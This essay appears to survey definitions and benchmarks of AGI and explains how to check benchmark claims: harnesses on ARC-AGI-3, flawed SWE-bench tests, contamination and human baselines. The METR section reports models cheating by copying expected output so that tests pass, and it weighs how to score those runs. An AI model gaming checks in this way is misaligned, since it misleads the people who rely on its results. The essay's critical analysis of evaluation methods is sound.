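In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from the skill it produces. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (what is built in before it starts), its experience, and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) restates this as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them.

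Two programs might learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 60% of its games against the same opponent, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the comparison is with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, and it measures how much data each needs, not how well each eventually performs. Chollet argues that a test of general AI should also assume knowledge similar to what people start with. His ARC-AGI tests are meant to do this, using puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. The definition gives a result only for a chosen scope of tasks, so a system has no single score that applies to every scope.

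*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the approach may be too narrow, and that a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way of showing it. A defender of Chollet can point out that his definition isn't tied to one kind of puzzle, so another tester could use card games or invented languages.

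The denominator is harder to defend in practice because a language model's experience includes an enormous amount of training text, much of which outsiders can't inspect. Chollet's exact version relies on algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from, so it also has to be approximated.

Chollet's measure would also classify systems differently from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. After a vast amount of training, a machine might surpass the best experts in practically every field, and so meet Bostrom's definition, while learning new skills less efficiently than a child. A high efficiency score would not show that a system had learned anything beyond the puzzles in the test.

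### Percentiles of skilled people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The Google DeepMind team, which included Legg, compared the scheme to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

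| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT and similar models of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | Competent AGI: none |
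| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | spelling and grammar checkers | Expert AGI: none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI: none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence: none |

The ratings in the table date from September 2023, although the researchers revised the paper two years later. They renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" in the revision, and older articles still use the original name.

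For Levels 2 to 4, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare its written English, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The tasks cover a wide range of mental work, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are not required. They rate a system by its minimum performance over most tasks, so a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most of them and may do much better on some.

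Superintelligence is in the bottom right corner of the table, which is for systems that do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. This is less demanding than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because Level 5 doesn't specify how far a system must surpass humans. A system that narrowly beat the best person at nearly everything would reach Level 5, but it wouldn't "greatly exceed" anyone. Genewein and colleagues, who compare ASI with tens of thousands of coordinated experts, would rate such a system much lower.

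The scheme's chief weakness as a test is that it has no list of tasks and no pass mark. Morris and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. "Most tasks" could mean 51%, but they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people count as generally intelligent without being able to do everything.

"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, which makes it harder for developers to build a system just to pass a fixed list. Testers can deny a system a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Confirming a level takes longer, because testers have to keep looking for failures until the only ones left are too unusual to matter in practice.

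### Ten domains with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks and the pass mark. It defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. Marcus, who objected to Huang's post, co-wrote the paper.

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which abilities the results reflected. Of the 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They rearrange the rest into ten domains, worth ten points each. The domains split into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, gives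 two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
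| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total AGI Score | 27% | 57% |

The domain points add up to the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and nearly a quarter of that gain came from solving unfamiliar problems on the spot. It gained nothing in long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a user's correction and applying it later unprompted. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, so it might have scored differently in another setting.

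These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November, relied on the published scores. "AI is 57% of the way to AGI" therefore describes a model from 2025. It also doesn't show how long the rest will take, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain than the first 57.

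Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on rankings based on one narrow skill, but objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% in speed and 0% in long-term memory storage earns nine points for speed, and Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean itself. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together, so the zero for memory storage would reduce both models' totals to zero. (The paper gives GPT-5's score as 58%, one point higher than in the table.)

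The objection applies more to partial scores than to the definition of AGI. A system scores 100% only with full marks in every domain, so strength in mathematics can't make up for missing memory. The problem returns if the pass mark is lower. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, made a forecast about a score of at least 95%. At that threshold, a system with no long-term memory storage would fail because it could score at most 90%, but one with half marks for storage and full marks elsewhere would pass.

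Morris and colleagues warned that many psychological tests may lack construct validity when applied to computers, meaning that they may not measure what they are supposed to. For example, a computer can easily store a string of digits that a person would struggle to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues do at least test many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for a weakness to go unnoticed because a system solved a broad task in some other way.

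An AGI Score can't support a claim of superintelligence. It measures a system against one well-educated adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults. Each domain is also worth at most ten points, so a system that just meets the test's requirements in mathematics scores the same there as one that surpasses every living mathematician.

### A profile without a total

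Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, present a second Google DeepMind framework, again with Legg among the authors. It also has ten parts, but they are not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
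- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a tenth of the total score.

The system first attempts many tasks for each faculty, ideally tasks that have never been public and that an independent party has checked. A large sample of people then attempts the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

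The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree in the United States. The Levels scheme instead compares systems with skilled adults. Suppose that 5% of the sample can program, and that a system writes better code than all the non-programmers and 30% of the programmers. A press release could truthfully say that the system outperforms 96.5% of the sample on that task, or that it is at the 30th percentile of skilled adults, which is below Competent.

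Burnell and colleagues explain how to read the profile without reducing it to one score. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it. Even then, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

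The paper profiles three hypothetical systems but no real one. Existing tests cover metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition poorly, and developers may have trained their models on the public tests. Google therefore launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to get the missing tests built (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

Burnell and colleagues raise the main difficulties themselves. They recommend testing the whole system, including its harness, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts work. But crediting the system with what its tools add is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They suggest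 giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still doesn't measure memory.

They also concede that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work, and insist on separate tests for any job the system will do.

### A test by occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, defines AGI in terms of jobs instead of mental faculties. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition used in the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in April and May 2026. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

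The professionals' performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the target doesn't rise as they start using better tools. Genewein and colleagues limit their experts to the technology of 2010 for the same reason.

The definition lets a system fail a tenth of the tasks within an occupation, but requires it to meet that standard in all the occupations it covers. If there were 400 of these and a system met the standard in all but court interpreting, it would not be AGI.

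Two of the conditions concern price and availability rather than ability. A system that does $50 worth of an accountant's work can qualify if it charges $240, but not if it charges $260. A laboratory's unreleased model wouldn't count until it went on sale, even if it outperformed everyone. Morris and colleagues argue against such conditions because legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system off the market. But price and availability matter to someone interested in how AI affects jobs.

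The short version of the definition is also misleading. A footnote to the institute's article summarises it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The full definition only requires a system to beat the 90th percentile, so one professional in ten could still do better. The footnote therefore describes something much closer to superintelligence.

No single exam covers every office job, so LEAP relies on its panel's opinion. Forecasters estimated the chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. They can consider evidence that a benchmark would miss, but the result depends on who is on the panel and how they interpret the definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that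 disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts.

Wording can also cause problems. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises an earlier question about what panellists would say in 2030, arguing that even its slowest scenario described something close to AGI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 and, if so, expected it to happen by 2050. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, gave much earlier dates for an AGI Score of 95 or more, with a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecasters may disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they were also predicting different events. A machine could match a well-educated adult in all ten domains long before it outperformed top accountants, lawyers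 and interpreters at their own jobs.

### One profile, three labels

Even when testers agree on the tasks and the people to compare a system with, the label can depend on the rule they use to combine the results. A hypothetical system, measured against skilled adults in ten domains, scores at the 99.9th percentile in seven, the 60th in two and the 5th in one. The table applies the performance levels of Morris and colleagues to these results under three rules.

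| Rule | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Take the mean of the ten percentiles | 82.4, between 50 and 90 | Competent |
| Take the highest level reached in most domains | at least the 99th percentile in seven of ten | Exceptional, formerly Virtuoso |
| Take the highest level reached in all domains | 5th percentile in the weakest domain | Emerging |

The measurements are the same in all three rows. Hendrycks and colleagues use a mean, but of points rather than percentiles. The Levels scheme uses "most", and Burnell and colleagues look for patterns that hold across all ten faculties. The "Emerging" label assumes that the system is at least as good as an unskilled person in its weakest domain. The system is not superintelligent under any of the rules, because one skilled adult in a thousand is better than it even in its seven best domains.

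"Most" needs a number before anyone can apply it. If it means more than half, the system is Exceptional. If it means 90%, nine domains must reach a level for the system to qualify for it. Only seven reach the 99th percentile, but nine reach the 50th, so the system drops two levels to Competent. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, so the lower label is probably closer to what they intended.

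The mean also depends on the units. Percentiles compress differences at the top. In a normal distribution, the 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, the 60th is about 0.25 above it, and the 5th is about 1.6 below it. If testers average the ten results in standard deviations, they get about 2.05, which corresponds to the 98th percentile. The mean rule then makes the system Expert instead of Competent.

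The choice of rule also affects which improvements change the label. Suppose the developer raises the weakest domain from the 5th percentile to the 60th. The mean percentile rises to 87.9 and the label stays at Competent under the mean rule, but under the "all" rule the system moves up from Emerging to Competent. If the developer instead raises the two middling domains to the 99.9th percentile and leaves the weakest unchanged, the mean passes 90 and the system becomes Expert under the mean rule, but it remains Emerging under the "all" rule. A company can therefore get a better label for its next model with much less work if it chooses the rule after seeing the results.

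## Checking a benchmark score offered as proof

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, three days before Huang's post. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a score of 99.9%. At a news conference that day, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

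Anyone checking a benchmark score offered as proof of superintelligence needs to know which harness the testers used, whether the tasks work, whether the model had already seen the answers, what counted as success, and who the humans in the comparison were.

### Which harness produced the score?

In ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent plays turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid without any instructions. It has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score reflects how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the agent solved 60% of the games.

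On launch day, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published its own results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same hidden set of games.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, Astra writes notes and chooses which to carry forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. If it works out that a red block opens a door and doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between turns and condenses the older parts of a long conversation, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

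ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The headline 99.9% is also the best of six adapter results. Another widely quoted figure, that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, comes from the "max" run, which scored 98.6%.

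OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the harness's effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

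ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings so that comparisons between companies are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If every company brings its own harness, a higher score may come from better memory software. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning gives it a handicap they didn't have. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and by that criterion Astra fell well short.

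Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score and about twice the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached in July. Astra's lead under the same harness is smaller than the headline suggested, but still very large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the Opus 5 result.

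A harness can also change while keeping its name. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announces a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. A score from before such a change isn't strictly comparable with a later one unless someone retests the older model with the new prompt.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a saturated score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much human work has neither. For example, a person who takes over a failing shop has to decide what would count as fixing it.

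Even so, the result surprised the people who built the test. They had expected AI systems to need many more actions than humans, even after learning to solve the games. But Astra, in its "max" run with the adapter, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation.

Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, reached a similar view on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, but he didn't accept the score as proof of AGI. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

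Later models have closed most of the remaining gap, at least with their makers' harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but doesn't name the harness used for each score. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026) on the foundation's annual results, gives lower scores for the same models under the Standard harness.

| Model | Higher published score | Standard harness | Gap in points |
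|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |

The higher scores come from provider adapters, although for Fable 5.2 this is inferred from the gap. Gemini's result shows that Google's models can now use an adapter too, though Live Science described it as inaccessible to rival developers. The leading model depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the higher scores, but Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points under the Standard harness, so a company that says it has "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" could be referring to either set of scores.

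### The same dispute in 2024

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already been through a similar argument over ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series. In each of its static puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, compared with about 5% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. With roughly 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5%.

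OpenAI's system used the extra computation mostly to make more attempts at each puzzle. It generated 6 candidate solutions per puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one before settling on an answer. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles exist for training, but it gave o3 a lot of practice with the format.

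Chollet, who created the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, because o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He expected it to do badly on the test's next version, ARC-AGI-2. In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the o3 that OpenAI had released, a different model from the preview. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A reader who had relied on the December score would have expected far more from the product.

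Later models overcame the weakness Chollet identified. ARC Prize's results for autumn 2026 list five models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's caution about o3 was justified, but o3's failures did not show that later models would be unable to solve such puzzles.

### Are the tasks sound?

A score also depends on the test's questions and answers being correct. Two of the best-known benchmarks turned out to contain many errors.

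SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. Automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems most likely to be faulty and found flaws in 59.4% of them, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If the 362 unaudited problems are sound, a programmer who solves everything correctly but fails all 82 flawed tests scores about 84%. Near that level, a model that gains another two points may simply have become better at guessing what a badly written test expects. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark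 was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September the research institute Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

Epoch also had to correct one of its own benchmarks, FrontierMath, which contains very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is meant to challenge specialists. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43.

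The best model at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 scored about 5% on the original problems, while GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected ones (OpenAI rounds this to 98%). These scores are not directly comparable, because wrong answers in the original key may have lowered the earlier model's score. But even if Tier 4 had the same 42% error rate as the whole benchmark, and the earlier model had solved every affected problem correctly, which is very unlikely, its corrected score would have been only about 47%. Most of the improvement must therefore be real. Astra later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Researchers who want a harder mathematical test now have to use problems that nobody has solved.

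Errors in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. A test that checks too little can pass a fix that doesn't work, while one that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is. An audit of failed problems will mainly find errors that lower scores. To find those that raise them, auditors also have to look at the problems that models appear to solve.

### Had the model seen the answers?

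Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then get a question right through memorization rather than by solving it. This can happen by accident because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, which can include benchmark questions that people have posted.

SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its problems come from public projects, where the original programmers' fixes are public too. In its audit, OpenAI found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. The benchmark therefore had faults that pushed scores in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancelled out.

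Testers can look for contamination in several ways:

- They can search the training data for passages that match the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and it misses translations and paraphrases.
- They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it continues with the exact wording of the second half.
- They can put a unique string of characters in the benchmark's files. A model that can repeat the string has probably seen the files, though a model that can't may still have seen the questions somewhere else.
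- They can compare the model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends.
- They can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the score falls.

Writing new questions is often the most convincing check, because it doesn't rely on the developer's cooperation. If the invented model that got 82 of 100 pharmacology questions right gets only 70 of 100 new ones, memorisation is a plausible explanation. The new questions might also be harder, which the testers can check by giving both sets to the same students. Even then, with only 100 questions in each set, 12 points is about the smallest gap that would be hard to attribute to chance.

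Keeping the test secret helps, but few tests are completely secret. ARC Prize runs commercial models on a "semi-private" set of games, so called because the games pass through the companies' servers during testing. Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems from the public, but it disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch had held some problems back from OpenAI as a check. A result on the held-back problems is better evidence than one on the rest.

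A model can also benefit from practice without having seen the answers. Developers can build thousands of games that resemble the public examples of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. That isn't cheating, and the model may learn something useful. But the benchmark is meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, and after that much practice the tasks are no longer very unfamiliar.

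### What counts as success?

ARC-AGI-3 gives models higher scores for using fewer actions, but the score doesn't include the cost of choosing those actions. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817. If the hidden set has 55 games, the number ARC Prize gave when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, that is about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers much less, roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

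METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures success in a different unit, the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. It has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

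For example, a model might succeed on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours. The model might finish a two-hour task in five minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it works. It also fails half of these tasks, so no one can rely on it for them. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the time horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The increase across these three models is much larger than the correction, but a 10% difference between two models could have been smaller than it.

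Cheating makes the measure harder to interpret. A model asked to speed up a program might instead copy the expected output from a file, and an automatic test could pass the result. In June 2026 METR gave three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider the figures robust.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. A model attempts 20 tasks that each take people four hours. It solves 8 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 6.

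| Treatment of the cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The model's time horizon is probably below four hours if cheating counts as failure, and probably above four hours if those runs are left out or counted as successes. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is what the model will deliver when someone gives it a job. Leaving those runs out is more defensible if the question is what the model can do without cheating, but it may have cheated mainly on the tasks it couldn't solve, in which case 57% is too high. Counting them as successes is the hardest to justify, although an automatic test that nobody checks would do that.

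In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds on most of even the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any in the test, and METR can only guess by how much. Reported horizons of 20 hours for one model and 40 for another are therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

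### Who were the humans?

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their own. In many of the games, six or more did. But a game could qualify even if eight of the ten failed, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game.

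OpenAI used the official records of play to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI was defending its model at the time, so it had an interest in a low human score. Its estimate is still compatible with ARC Prize's figure of 100%, because that figure describes what at least some people in a group can do.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same gap between the group and the individual. ARC Prize tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. As a group they solved every puzzle that was kept, while the average person solved about 60%. A model that scored 70% would therefore be above the average person and below "human level" on the same chart.

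ARC-AGI-2 mainly counts correct answers, so its human results show that each puzzle is solvable. ARC-AGI-3 also uses human results in its scoring. ARC Prize tested about 500 people, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up, the baseline on hard levels describes a more capable group than the general public. Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels, so on those levels it beat the typical successful player, which is more impressive than beating the typical participant. A claim of superintelligence would require beating the best player, which Astra did not necessarily do.

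*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes standards for comparing AI models with people. The researchers reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in how evaluators designed and reported them. They recommend that evaluators define the population they want to compare a model with, recruit enough people from it, and give people and models the same test items. They also recommend accounting for differences in instructions and effort, reporting the uncertainty in the human score, and publishing enough detail for others to check it.

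ARC-AGI-3 does fairly well by these standards. It has hundreds of paid participants, a clear population, and games that were new to everyone. Equal conditions are the hardest standard to meet. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, that let it write and run its own code. For the maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize warns that these results reflect the model and its tools together.

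### A checklist for a new announcement

- Which exact model took the test, and is it the one that people can use?
- Who ran the test, and does the organisation that runs the benchmark report the same score?
- What could the model remember, look up or run, and how many attempts did it get?
- Did the older or rival model in the comparison take the same version of the test with the same harness?
- Is the score the best of several runs, and what were the others?
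- Has anyone audited the tasks, and how many were faulty?
- Could the developer have seen the questions, and does the score hold up on new ones?
- What exactly earned a point, and how did the testers treat cheating?
- Does "human level" mean the average person, the typical successful one, an expert, or anyone in the group?
- Is the score so close to the maximum, or the task so close to the longest in the test, that the result no longer separates systems?

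## From many scores to a claim about general capability

A benchmark score that passes every check on that list shows how well one model, in one harness, does one set of tasks. Concluding that the model is generally capable requires at least three more assumptions. The first is that a model that gets 82 of 100 pharmacology questions right knows pharmacology, but the questions may mostly test memory for drug names. The second is that a model with similar scores in law and physics can handle most other subjects, but it may be bad at exactly the subjects nobody tested. The third is that the model will do as well at work as it does in tests, but a hospital pharmacy may need skills that no exam covers.

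### What a test measures

Psychologists have the same problem with people, because nobody can measure anxiety or intelligence directly in the way one can measure height. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. The construct is the quality itself, such as anxiety or mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to AI and puts two requirements at its core:

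- Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree. A model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on others.
- Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. If scores on a mathematics benchmark follow scores on a reading benchmark just as closely as they follow other mathematics scores, the benchmark may partly be a reading test.

Language models meet the convergent requirement much better than the discriminant one. Epoch AI calculated how strongly scores on pairs of benchmarks correlate, where 1 means perfect agreement. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a model's results in one field predict its results in another almost as well as they predict its results on further tests in the same field.

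This may be evidence of a general ability behind all the scores, but scores can also correlate without one. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more training and score higher on nearly everything, so scores would rise together even if the underlying skills were largely unrelated. Epoch itself warns that training computation and release date affect the correlations.

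### Benchmarks presented as general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

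Raji and colleagues discuss two benchmarks that researchers treated as tests of general ability. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, which one of its creators later described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. GLUE is a set of English-language tasks that its creators presented as a general test of language understanding. According to Raji and colleagues, a real test of a general ability would choose its tasks systematically or derive them from a theory of that ability, but the tasks in these benchmarks looked more like a collection of whatever was easily available. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

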